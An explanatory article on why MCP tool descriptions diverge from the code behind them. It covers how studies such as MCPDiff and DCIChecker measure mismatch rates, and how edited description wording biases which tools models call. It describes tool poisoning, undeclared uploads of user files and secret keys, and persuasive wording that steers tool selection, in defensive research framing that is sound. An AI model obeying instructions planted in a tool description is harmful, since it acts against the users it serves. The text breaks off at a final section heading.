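# Why tool descriptions differ from what tools do in LLM agent systems, and how sandbox tests check them

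## How an agent chooses a component it has not tried

A large language model (LLM) on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets the model act. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then decides what to do next. The things an agent can call on are its components. Most are tools, such as a function that looks up the weather or edits a file, but a component can also be an API (a programming interface to somebody else's service), another model or another agent. People who build agents rarely write all of these themselves. They connect components from outside providers, sometimes hundreds of them, and let the model choose which to use.

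The model chooses a tool it has not tried based on the tool description, which the provider writes. The description consists of a name, a prose passage and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts. The model normally has no access to the implementation, the code that runs when it calls the tool, and the usual protocols do not require the provider to keep the description consistent with that code.

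### One call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the de facto standard among those protocols. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes three roles in it. The host is the application a person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. An MCP server is a program that offers tools. Each client runs inside the host and handles communication with one server.

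People can find servers through registries, which are public catalogues where providers list what they offer. The official registry requires a provider to prove ownership of a GitHub account or a web domain before publishing under its name. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the catalogue holds only metadata that points to the software, and its maintainers leave the scanning of server code to package hosts and to the marketplaces that copy the listings. In Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the maintainers advise users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". They will remove a server whose marketing copy is unrelated to its implementation, but not one that is merely buggy. A listing is therefore decent evidence of who published a server but very weak evidence of what the server does.

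Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, uses a weather lookup to show what happens once the host has a server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry with the name `get_weather`, the description "Get current weather information for a location", and a schema with one required argument, `location`, which takes a city name or zip code. The client puts this entry into the model's context, the text the model works from, along with the user's question and the entries for every other available tool. The model chooses `get_weather` and sets `location` to "New York". The client sends that as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs whatever code lies behind the name. It returns a line of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy skies, which the model uses to answer the user.

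No one looks at the code at any point in this sequence. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather tool like this one, whose code also stores the queried city in a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had an innocent reason, such as improving later recommendations. But the client would send the same messages and receive the same forecast whether or not the code did these extra things.

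MCP includes some checks on the form of a tool's results. A provider can publish an output schema, for example one that requires a temperature as a number and the conditions as text. The server must then return results in that format, and the client should verify that it did, but a wrong temperature still passes if it is a number. Providers can also attach annotations, which are short labels such as `readOnlyHint`, which declares that a tool changes nothing. When annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client could do with a label it had no reason to trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. In a March post, the protocol's maintainers warn that "An untrusted server can lie" and that a provider can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). They say anyone who needs a guarantee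 should get it from network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment in which software can't damage anything outside.

MCP also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but that person usually has little more to go on than the provider's own text. The November 2025 version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level, and that hosts should treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and sessions, so that each request now stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026), but it did not add a comparison of descriptions with code.

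### A specification that is also a prompt

Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, point out that a tool description is both a specification and part of the model's prompt. As a specification, it sets out what the tool should do and what arguments it needs. The client also loads it into the same context as the user's instructions, so its wording affects how the model reasons and which tools it calls.

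Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives a small example of how a tool's description affects the way a model uses the tool. After launching a web search tool for Claude, the company's engineers noticed that the model was needlessly adding "2025" to its search queries, which skewed the results. They fixed this by improving the tool description. The fix worked because an agent takes the description as input, whereas editing the manual for ordinary software doesn't change how the program behaves.

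A provider who rewrites a description to win more calls, or better-formed ones, can see whether the rewrite worked, but may get no signal when a description becomes inaccurate. The model cannot inspect the code, and Shen and colleagues note that the protocol does not validate the free text in the description field or the prose that providers can put inside the input schema. Some of that text was not written for a model. If a developer supplies no explicit description, the Python software kit for MCP uses the docstring, the comment that programmers leave at the top of a function for each other. If there is no docstring either, the model sees a tool with no prose description.

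Shi and colleagues argue that agents differ in this respect from older settings, such as mobile apps whose store pages misdescribed them. A person read the store page and could bring some experience and suspicion to it before installing the app, whereas an agent plans directly from the description.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues give the problem a formal definition. They treat a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$, where $D$ is the description (name, prose and schema together) and $C$ is the code. From each side they take two things: the function, written $\Phi$, and the effects on the surroundings, written $\Psi$. A mismatch exists when

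$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}).$$

The definition requires a tool's claimed function to equal its actual function, and its declared effects to include every actual effect. A tool that does less or more than its provider claims fails the first condition. A tool fails the second only if it has an effect that the provider did not declare, so a tool that never writes to disk still meets this condition if its provider warns that it may.

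Seven types follow, and one example, a tool for finding files, is enough to show them all.

| Type | Formal condition | Description the model reads | What the code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | $\Phi_{\text{claim}} \subset \Phi_{\text{act}}$ | "Search local files by name." | Searches local files, then cloud storage too |
| Overclaimed function | $\Phi_{\text{act}} \subset \Phi_{\text{claim}}$ | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches local files only |
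| Misclaimed function | $\Phi_{\text{claim}} \cap \Phi_{\text{act}} = \emptyset$ | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | No single $\Phi_{\text{claim}}$ | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | An undeclared effect costs more than a threshold $\tau$ | "Search local files by name." | Indexes the entire disk, then searches |
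| Undeclared state change | An undeclared effect alters lasting state | "Search local files by name." | Opens the folder's permissions to every user, then searches |
| Undeclared data transfer | An undeclared effect sends sensitive data outside | "Search local files by name." | Searches, and uploads the query to a remote server |

These mismatches also occur in published servers, where Shi and colleagues flagged about one tool in ten. One tool is presented as a local weather forecast but queries exchange rates. Another, for converting PDF files "local" to the user's machine, uploads them to an external service. A third places orders on a cryptocurrency exchange. Its description includes a confirmation prompt that requires the user's approval, but the code submits the order directly. This overclaim is much worse than a missing cloud search because the missing feature is a safeguard.

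Some tools fit more than one of the four function types, and others fit none. Searching cloud storage by file name means sending the file name to the cloud, so the table's example of an undeclared function is arguably an undeclared data transfer as well. Shi and colleagues allow for such overlaps and classify each case by its primary type. A tool described as searching local and cloud files, but which actually searches local files and a network drive, satisfies none of the four conditions, though it plainly fails the general definition. Ambiguous descriptions fit the formula least well, because "process local files" doesn't specify a claimed function that the actual one could equal. Someone also has to choose the threshold $\tau$, and a disk index that is a nuisance on a laptop may go unnoticed on a server. These problems don't invalidate the definition, but they mean that two careful people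 can label the same tool differently.

### The same tool in different hands

The definition treats a component's function as a fixed property of its code. But someone choosing a component needs to know, more narrowly, whether a particular agent will succeed with it on that agent's tasks, in the setting where it will run.

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, analyze capability in models, but their analysis also applies to tools. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". To test for that, an evaluator needs a range of queries, a success condition for each query, and a fixed set of background conditions. They illustrate this with an imaginary appraiser, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, because he may have been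 lucky. Repeated correct verdicts on vases from another dynasty count only to the extent that those vases resemble Ming ones. Bad lighting may also make him fail even if he has the ability.

Harding and Sharadin draw from the lighting example that failure in one setting does not show the ability to be absent, and as philosophy that seems right. For the person choosing a component it is little comfort. If the room will always be dark, Kevin's performance in the dark is what matters. The useful quantity is a conditional success rate,

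$$s = \Pr(\text{success} \mid T, q, a, b),$$

where $T$ is the component, $q$ the kind of task, $a$ the calling agent and $b$ the background conditions. If any of the four changes, the rate can change with it.

What counts as success needs care too. *A Baseline Assessment for the Agentic Web Technology Stack* (2026) defines a tool use success rate over all the calls that agents make while performing a set of tasks:

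$$TUSR = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} tsi(u),$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of calls and $tsi(u)$ equals 1 if the call names a tool that exists and the execution succeeds, and 0 otherwise. This is easy to compute and catches crashes and invented tool names. But the weather tool that queries exchange rates could score a perfect 1 on it, provided the currency service stays up. A success condition has to refer to the task, and for most tasks someone must then judge the answer.

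There is decent evidence that success with a tool depends partly on which model calls it. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they act, called MCP tools more accurately than other models and had fewer failed calls. Calls also failed more often when the task combined several parts. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a desktop computer and found that MCP tools raised accuracy for most models, but by different amounts. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in those tests, so the rates will have changed, but differences between models very likely remain.

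A call can go wrong before the tool's code runs. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts a call as correct only if the agent selects the right tool and supplies the right arguments, and tracks how an early mistake causes errors in the calls that depend on it. The same tool can therefore look reliable in a one-step test but unreliable at the end of a long chain of calls.

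Whether a tool call succeeds also depends on conditions outside the caller. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) divides failures at the boundary between agent and server into timing failures, where a result comes late or never, and content failures, where it arrives but is wrong or unusable. Access can also vary, because MCP requires servers to limit the rate of calls and lets them offer different tools to callers with different permissions.

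A description can be true and still mislead a particular caller. Hasan and colleagues describe a Yahoo Finance server with a tool for historical share prices. The tool's description offered a choice between a `period` argument and "start and end". Nothing in it was false, but it didn't properly name the start and end arguments or give a date format. The agent handled requests such as the last month of prices well. When users asked what had happened around the previous March, the model could not work out how to write a bounded range, so it used `period` and retrieved several years of data, which took more time and money. A modified version of the server named `start_date` and `end_date` and gave the format, and the model began to request only the dates it needed. The original wording might have been adequate for a more capable model that could guess the format unaided.

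### How mismatches arise, and what tool poisoning is

Mismatches, as defined here, need not be intentional, and they have several causes. Some developers write carelessly, or describe the tool they hope to finish rather than the one they have. Others omit behaviour they consider housekeeping, such as logging a query. Providers also have an incentive to write flattering descriptions because they want models to choose their tools, especially when each call earns money. Some descriptions become outdated when the code changes after publication. A few providers deliberately write a routine description for code that does something the user would refuse.

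Deliberate mismatch is easy to confuse with tool poisoning, an attack in which someone plants instructions to the model inside a tool description. Poisoning exploits the fact that the description also serves as a prompt. In the poisoning cases that *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) tests, the poisoned tool never runs. Its description steers the model into misusing a second, legitimate tool, and its own code could match its stated function exactly. An undeclared side effect, by contrast, does harm when the tool's code runs, and the description may contain no instructions to the model.

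The terms are not quite settled. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls planted instructions explicit poisoning, and calls it implicit poisoning when a provider exaggerates a tool's merits so that models will prefer it. A testable exaggeration, such as claiming a feature the code lacks, is an overclaim in Shi and colleagues' sense. Praise like "best" is harder to classify because it may influence the model's choice without claiming any specific function.

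A filter that searches descriptions for suspicious commands may catch explicit poisoning, but it would find nothing suspicious in "Search local files by name", even if the code did something else. Ye and colleagues note that even human experts struggle to spot such a mismatch between description and code unless they inspect the code carefully.

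## Studies that compare tool descriptions with source code

Checking thousands of tool descriptions against source code by hand is too slow, but many MCP servers publish their code, so a program can read it instead. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gathered 124,267 distinct projects with accessible code from 17 marketplaces. In 2026, two teams used language models to read samples of such servers and count how often descriptions and code disagree. One reported substantial mismatches in about 13% of servers. The other found mismatches in 9.93% of tools, spread over 35% of servers. The two teams counted different things, and the accuracy reported for the second measurement needs a correction.

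### MCPDiff and the project's documentation

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, ran a program called MCPDiff on 10,240 servers. MCPDiff parses the source files to find which functions call which others. It treats any function that no other function calls as an entry point and follows every call from there. Each resulting call chain contains an entry function and the code it relies on. A language model then summarises what each chain does. It also summarises the features that the developer lists in the README and manifest.

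MCPDiff converts both sets of summaries into vectors, which are lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. It compares these vectors to estimate how much of the code's functionality the documentation covers. If a server's code had ten features and its documentation covered seven, the score would be roughly 70%. Li and colleagues call a score between 80% and 100% a "mostly match", between 40% and 80% a "partial match", and anything lower a "rare match".

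Li and colleagues found 5,303 full matches, 3,544 mostly matches, 1,079 partial matches and 314 rare matches. The last two groups make up 13.6% of the sample, which they report as "about 13%" with substantial mismatch. The table divides the sample by GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, and by marketplace. Some servers appear in more than one marketplace.

| Group | Servers | Full match | Partial or rare match |
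|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 stars | 7,858 | 53.5% | 13.6% |
| 10–99 stars | 1,874 | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| 100–999 stars | 404 | 44.1% | 9.4% |
| 1,000–9,999 stars | 86 | 29.1% | 24.4% |
| 10,000 stars or more | 19 | 21.1% | 26.3% |
| MCP World | 5,819 | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| MCP Market | 3,545 | 50.4% | 22.3% |
| Smithery | 3,357 | 56.6% | 13.6% |

A server's popularity is weak evidence that its description matches its code. Li and colleagues stress that rare matches disappear among servers with 10,000 stars or more, but there are only 19 such servers. At the 3.5% rate of the least popular group, a set of 19 would contain no rare match about half the time. Partial and rare matches together are more common above 1,000 stars, at 26 of 105 servers, probably because popular projects grow large and few developers list every function of a large project in its README. Marketplaces differ more than popularity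 groups do, and that comparison covers thousands of servers, but the study doesn't establish what causes the difference.

Three cases show what MCPDiff detects. The documentation of `zerops-mcp` describes a read-only GitHub integration, but the code contains an `updateUser` function that changes user information. The documentation of `longport-mcp` describes access to a brokerage's API but omits the functions that submit and cancel real orders. In `mcpx-py`, a framework for building MCP software, Li and colleagues found an undocumented function, `killtree`, that can terminate any process on the machine and its child processes.

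These are omissions from the documentation, which is separate from the tool description. An agent connected to `longport-mcp` receives the server's list of tools, so the model can see the name `submit_order`, but a person who installed the server after reading the README may be surprised by that tool. A function in the code also isn't necessarily a tool. MCPDiff's rule for entry points would include a leftover function that no agent can call, and Li and colleagues do not show that `killtree` is available to a model.

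MCPDiff also ignores features that the documentation lists but the code lacks, because Li and colleagues were looking for concealed behaviour and did not count such overclaims as a threat. They report no comparison of MCPDiff's scores with human judgements, so its error rate in comparing documentation with code is unknown.

### DCIChecker and the single tool

Shi and colleagues built a program, DCIChecker, to compare each tool's code with the description that the model receives. They took their servers from the dataset behind *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) and kept only those written in Python, the most common language for MCP servers. This gave them 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers.

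DCIChecker finds each tool's description and function by searching the source code for the four usual ways Python developers register tools. It then follows the function's calls into the rest of the project, up to three levels deep, and bundles the code it finds. It skips routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic, but separately lists sensitive calls: web requests, file deletions, operating system commands, and reads of the settings where programs keep passwords and keys. It also records the arguments of those calls when it can.

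Tracing function calls three levels deep seems to be enough for most tools. Shi and colleagues traced 9,975 tools and found that about 85% stopped calling further project code within two levels. At the third level, only 4.7% of the remaining calls led to more of the project's own functions.

The PDF converter that uploads supposedly local files shows why the list of sensitive calls is useful, since the upload is a web request. Other cases are just as easy to see with the code in hand:

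- A developer described a database tool as able to "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database." The code runs any SQL command without validating it and makes the changes permanent.
- A tool that supposedly echoes a message back also appends the server's secret key to the reply.
- A tool for saving generated code to a file also changes the file's permissions so that it can run as a program.

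DCIChecker then sends the description and the bundle to a language model in two separate calls with opposed prompts. The study used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The direct prompt gives the model the role of a specialist in finding descriptions that are consistent with their code. In the reverse prompt, the model is a specialist in finding inconsistent descriptions and is instructed to look for any evidence of deviation. Both prompts include the same seven types of mismatch, and the model answers each with a label and a reason.

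If the labels agree, DCIChecker accepts them. If they differ, even only in the type of mismatch, it uses a third prompt to have the model arbitrate. This prompt instructs the model to read the description and code before the two earlier arguments, then decide whether the alleged mismatch is real or a "trivial nitpick".

Of the 19,200 tools, 17,030 had both a description and code to compare. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of the comparable tools and 9.93% of all tools. Flagged tools appeared on 775 servers (35%). Overclaims were the most common type, at 35.4% of flagged tools. Functional mismatches, including overclaims, accounted for 75.2%, and undeclared side effects made up the rest.

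The 183 servers with three or more flagged tools make up 8.27% of the servers in the sample but have 60.3% of all flagged tools. Server size may explain part of this, because a server with 50 tools would have about five flagged ones at the average rate, and Shi and colleagues do not adjust for the number of tools. Either way, if a registry has few reviewers, they should read a server's other descriptions after finding a bad one.

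### How the wording of the question changes the verdict

To measure accuracy, Shi and colleagues drew 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers then checked all 400 against the code, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 197 real mismatches. The published rates translate into these counts:

| Prompt | Tools flagged, of 400 | Real mismatches found, of 197 | False alarms |
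|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 97 | 93 (47%) | 4 |
| Reverse only | 250 | 197 (100%) | 53 |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 192 (97%) | 8 |

The model, the code and the descriptions were the same in all three rows. The model missed more than half of the real mismatches when prompted to confirm consistency, and none when prompted to find fault, but about one in five of the mismatches it reported under the fault-finding prompt was not real. An estimate of how common mismatches are, if based on only one of these prompts, would therefore depend heavily on which one the researchers used.

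Going by the rates, the two prompts gave different answers on 153 tools, 104 of which had a real mismatch. The arbitrating call settled most of these disagreements correctly, confirming 99 of the real mismatches and dismissing 45 of the 49 false alarms. In all five mismatches that DCIChecker missed, the reverse prompt was right and the arbitrating call overruled it.

Shi and colleagues also built a test set of 560 tools, half of them with mismatches that a language model wrote to order and a person selected. The direct prompt alone found 92% of these mismatches, compared with 47% of those in real tools. A mismatch written to illustrate a definition is presumably much more obvious than one a developer produces by accident, so a detector's score on planted mismatches is weak evidence of how well it works on published tools.

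The full method also did well on the planted cases, finding 263 of 280. It was weaker on ambiguous descriptions, finding 26 of 40, which is unsurprising because the definition fits them loosely.

Other scanners found far fewer of the 197 real mismatches. Agent Scan, a security scanner for agents and MCP servers, flagged 50. Semgrep, a general scanner for code flaws, flagged 5. Neither was built to compare descriptions with code, so a clean report from such a scanner is not evidence that a description is accurate.

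In *SkillConsist*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in asking a model for a verdict. They studied agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a procedure. They gave DeepSeek-V4 Pro the files of 500 popular skills and asked it to report inconsistencies. The model flagged 66% of the inconsistent skills, and 72% of the skills it flagged were inconsistent. But when it also had to identify the inconsistency, only 12% of its findings were valid. It often flagged the right skill for the wrong reason, which is little help to someone who has to repair it.

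### Correcting for the sample

The 97% in the table is the recall, the share of real mismatches that DCIChecker finds. It applies only to the 400 sampled tools, because flagged tools make up half of the sample but only 11% of the whole collection. The collection has about eight times as many unflagged tools as flagged ones, so missed mismatches lower recall far more there than in the sample.

The correction applies each group's error rate to the full size of that group. The reviewers rejected 8 of the 200 flagged tools, so 96% of flags were right. They found mismatches in 5 of the 200 unflagged tools, a miss rate of 2.5%. With 1,907 flagged and 15,123 unflagged tools, the estimated number of real mismatches is

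$$1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} + 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 1{,}831 + 378 = 2{,}209.$$

That is 13.0% of the 17,030 comparable tools, rather than 11.2%. The recall becomes

$$\frac{1{,}831}{2{,}209} \approx 83\%.$$

DCIChecker's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, stays at 96%, because it concerns only the flagged group.

The corrected recall is uncertain because it depends on five tools. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for a rate of 5 in 200 is about 1.1% to 5.7%. This would mean about 160 to 870 missed mismatches, with recall falling from 92% to 68% as that number rises. The prevalence estimate varies less, from roughly 12% to 16%.

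By the same calculation, the reverse prompt's precision would fall much more, from 79% in the sample to below 40% if it were run alone on the whole collection. At most 8 of its 53 false alarms can have come from the flagged half of the sample, so at least 45 came from the 200 unflagged tools. On the whole collection, it would mark between 5,700 and 6,200 tools as mismatched, of which about 2,200 would have a real mismatch.

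A team can avoid this correction for sampling by reviewing every skill. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, had two people read all 4,556 skills in their dataset, which took each of them about nine working days. Neither reviewer saw the other's verdicts or those of the team's program, SkillScope. The program found 413 of the 428 skills with undisclosed security-relevant behaviour, a recall of 96.5%. The 15 it missed were among more than 4,000 unflagged skills. A random check of 200 of those would probably have found one miss or none, so a sample of that size can reveal little about errors this rare.

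### Why the prevalence figures cannot be compared

After the correction, DCIChecker's estimate is 13% of tools, and MCPDiff's is 13.6% of servers. These percentages are close only by coincidence, because a server usually has several tools, so a given rate per tool produces a higher rate per server. DCIChecker's figure per server is 35%.

The programs also compare different texts with the code and count different failures. If a developer promises cloud search but never builds it, DCIChecker counts a mismatch and MCPDiff does not. A server with twenty documented features and one secret upload would score about 95% in MCPDiff and be rated "mostly match", while DCIChecker should flag the tool responsible. A project with a thin README but careful tool descriptions would score badly in MCPDiff and do well in DCIChecker.

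Shi and colleagues tried MCPDiff's method on their own test tools. They found no public version they could run, so they rebuilt it from the published account. The rebuilt version found 90 of the 197 real mismatches. Among the planted cases, it caught 38 of 40 undeclared data transfers but only 11 of 40 overclaims, roughly as expected from its design. A reconstruction by a competing team is an imperfect test, and MCPDiff was made to score whole servers, but the result suggests that MCPDiff's 13.6% figure leaves out many cases that Shi and colleagues would count as mismatches.

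The share of skills counted as inconsistent with their descriptions depends heavily on the definition of inconsistency. He et al. counted a skill as inconsistent only if its code did something security-relevant outside the scope of its description, and 9.4% of skills met that definition. They put another 24.3% in a separate category because the description was merely less detailed than the code, as when a skill described as producing a report writes it to a particular folder. Counting those as mismatches too would have raised the share to about a third.

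Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, used a much broader definition and reported that 80.0% of 49,943 skills deviated. They listed 29 capabilities, such as reading files or using the network, and counted a deviation whenever a capability appeared in the metadata but not in the code and instructions, or the other way round. A skill can therefore deviate even if its written instructions openly tell the agent to use the network, because the rule treats instructions as behaviour, not disclosure. The 80% figure is a fair measure of incomplete metadata, but it is not the share of skills that deceive anyone.

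For someone connecting an MCP server, the corrected per-tool rate of 13% is the most useful of these numbers. It is based on the text the model reads, it includes cases where the description claims something the code doesn't do, and people checked a sample of the verdicts. However, it covers only public Python servers and counts an abandoned hobby project the same as a widely used one.

### Causes visible in the code

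The easiest cause to trace is neglect of the docstring, which the Python software kit uses as the tool's description when the developer supplies no other. Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description, so they could not be compared with their code and are not among the 1,907 flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suspect that some developers do not know that the kit takes descriptions from docstrings.

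Many of the overclaims probably describe features that had not been built, as Shi and colleagues suggest. Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in skills, where 218 of 442 inconsistencies were promised features that had not been implemented, and only 41 were undeclared behaviours. Developers may never hear that a feature is missing, because an agent that gets a poor result can try another tool.

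Overclaims are also the hardest type to prove. A checker can show that a tool uploads a file by finding one call, but to show that a feature is missing, it has to rule out every place the feature could be. Meng and colleagues' program reports a missing counterpart only after it has searched everything relevant. When they removed that requirement, its false alarms rose from 278 to 5,039. DCIChecker has no such requirement and stops at three levels, so it could report a feature as missing when it is in an external library. Its 96% precision suggests this was not common.

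Shared templates are a third likely cause. On servers with more than one flagged tool, 66% of the flagged tools had that server's most common type of mismatch. Shi and colleagues suggest that developers repeat the same habits and boilerplate across tools. The figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a server whose two flagged tools have different mismatches still contributes 50%. Wu and colleagues found more specific signs of copying in skills, where developers often declared access to credentials or settings that their code never used, as if they had pasted the declaration from another project.

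Researchers cannot tell from code alone whether a developer meant to mislead. Wu and colleagues attributed 81.1% of the deviations they classified to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. They assigned some of these labels with fixed rules and the others with a language model, and their human validation did not cover these labels. Most mismatches are plausibly innocent, but the exact split deserves little weight. The evidence for the other causes is also indirect, since it consists of patterns in finished code and none of these teams asked the developers what had happened.

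### What the code does not contain

Many tools are thin wrappers that pass a request to a company's service and return the response. The wrapper's code shows what it sends but not what the service does with it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested live services from 27 vendors and found that some silently discard part of a request. One people-search service returned 28,417 results for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When the researchers wrote the range with a hyphen instead of the comma the vendor expected, the service reported success but returned 160,884 results, the same number as with no size filter. An agent could therefore get results for a different request even if the wrapper had no bugs and its description matched its code.

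Often, a tool's source code isn't available to compare with its description. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools on the official registry's remote servers that responded in July 2026. Remote servers run on the provider's machines, so even if a provider publishes the source code, a reader can't confirm that the server is running that version.

A tool's behaviour can also depend on conditions that arise only when it runs. It may take an upload address from a settings file, or load a module by a name it constructs while running. DCIChecker replaces arguments it cannot work out with a placeholder, so the model's input may show that data leaves the machine but not where it goes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their static analysis misses such behaviour, and that someone who knows which patterns it looks for could evade it. Code can also go undetected without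 being written to evade analysis. Of the 15 skills SkillScope missed, 14 contained operations its keyword list did not cover, such as calls made through a vendor's own software kit.

Comparing a tool's code with its description also reveals little about how good the tool's results are. A tool that translates badly or searches a poor index may still match its description, although an agent might be better off without it.

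The number of mismatches is also a poor guide to the damage they do. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 49 real inconsistencies in skills, built a task around each, and ran three models with the original skill and with a minimally repaired one. The repairs raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average score from 0.741 to 0.877, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's only from 0.870 to 0.893. Both models read the skill in nearly every run. Haiku followed the inconsistency and failed as a result in 30% of runs. DeepSeek did so in 12%, because it more often noticed the problem and worked around it. Across the three models, 41 of the 97 such failures came from skills that promised missing features, more than from any other type of inconsistency. Fan and colleagues designed the tasks to trigger the inconsistencies, so these rates describe what happens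 once an agent runs into one and don't measure how often that happens in ordinary work.

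## Experiments that change the wording of descriptions

To measure how much a tool description's wording affects a model's choices, researchers change the description and keep the tool the same. Any change in the model's choices should then come from the wording. Comparing descriptions with code shows how often the two disagree, but it doesn't measure this effect.

### Two identical tools with different descriptions

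In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose simplest cases give a model one request and one suitable tool. They added a second tool to each case, with an identical interface but an edited description. They ran every case with the tools in both orders, in case models favour the first one listed. They measured the correct usage rate, which is the share of cases in which the model called a tool at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones.

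GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model whose parameters are public, both used a tool with a suitably edited description over ten times more than the same tool with its original description. Among single edits, assertive wording had the largest effect, making GPT-4.1 up to seven times more likely to choose a tool. Claiming that a tool was "actively maintained" also strongly increased its use. Mentioning companies such as OpenAI and Google reliably led models to choose a tool more often. Combining several edits in one description produced the strongest bias.

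Faghih and colleagues then tested the most effective edits against each other on 17 models. Assertive wording and the combined edits did best, and claims of active maintenance worked especially well on proprietary models. Neither model size nor reasoning reduced the edits' influence much in this experiment, though crude praise may influence today's models less often than those of 2025.

The score depends only on the calls a model writes, so a tool with an edited description could win without running. A provider can therefore gain calls by adding a sentence that takes a minute to write, and the protocol does not penalize false claims. Providers who describe their tools plainly lose calls to those who don't, so they have a reason to embellish too. Once everyone claims to offer the best tool, the claim no longer helps anyone, but a provider who dropped it would still lose calls.

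Some of this embellishment also falls outside Shi and colleagues' definition of a mismatch, which covers only a tool's function and effects. If an abandoned tool's description still calls it actively maintained, a checker that compares the description with the code has no basis for flagging that claim.

### Badly written descriptions and false ones

Hasan and colleagues, at Queen's University in Canada, studied a more ordinary fault, which is that many descriptions give the model too little to work with. They collected 856 tools from 103 MCP servers that earlier evaluations had used. From Anthropic's guidance and 15 other sources, they derived a rubric with six components:

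- Purpose: what the tool does and what it returns.
- Guidelines: when and how to use it.
- Limitations: known constraints and cases where it fails.
- Parameter explanation: what each argument means, beyond its data type.
- Length and completeness: at least three or four sentences, and more for a complex tool.
- Examples: illustrations of correct use.

Three small models from different companies scored every component from 1 to 5. If the average fell below 3, Hasan and colleagues recorded a "smell", a software engineering term for a weakness that suggests trouble but isn't itself an error. For example, an Airbnb search tool scored 3, 2 and 3 for purpose, and the average of about 2.7 made this a smell.

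By this standard, 97.1% of the tools had at least one smell. The most common were unstated limitations (89.8%) and missing usage guidelines (89.3%). The least common was an unclear purpose (56%). The 23 servers from official organisations, such as GitHub and PayPal, did no better than the 80 from the community.

A description can have a smell and still be true. PayPal's `create_invoice`, one of the low-scoring examples, has the description "Creates PayPal Invoice Link," which is too short to be much help but may be true. The scoring models saw only the descriptions, so they couldn't detect false ones. The "local" PDF converter that uploads its users' files could have scored 5 for purpose if its developer had written a few clear sentences about local conversion. A registry that required high rubric scores would therefore get fuller descriptions, but not necessarily more accurate ones. Because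 the scores don't measure accuracy, the 97.1% figure doesn't conflict with the estimate that about 13% of tools have descriptions that disagree with their code.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the code as well as the descriptions in *From Docs to Descriptions*. They gathered 10,831 servers in March 2025, had GPT-4o-mini list the problems in each pair of description and code, and sorted those problems into 18 types of defect.

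| Dimension | Defects and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449), unclear boundaries (1,137), undeclared behaviour (931), non-existent behaviour (572), wrong parameter type (203), inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894), confusing account of the function (3,572), no statement of when to use the tool (2,972), confusing statement of when to use it (1,583) |
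| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093), of parameters (1,285), of side effects (773) or of parameter types (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904), too many technical terms (467), useless qualifiers (324), repetition (154) |

Most of these defects are faults of writing. The most common one, a duplicated tool name, isn't a fault in any single description, since `read_file` is a reasonable name until an agent connects to two servers that both use it. Only the accuracy dimension is mostly about whether descriptions are true, and its most common defect is a description that gives an argument the wrong meaning.

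The counts of accuracy problems are probably too high. Wang and colleagues asked a small model to look for problems and reported no error rate for its answers. Even a much stronger model raised many false alarms when Shi and colleagues prompted it to find fault. The counts are better evidence of which kinds of error developers make than of how many servers have them.

### Choosing between equivalent servers

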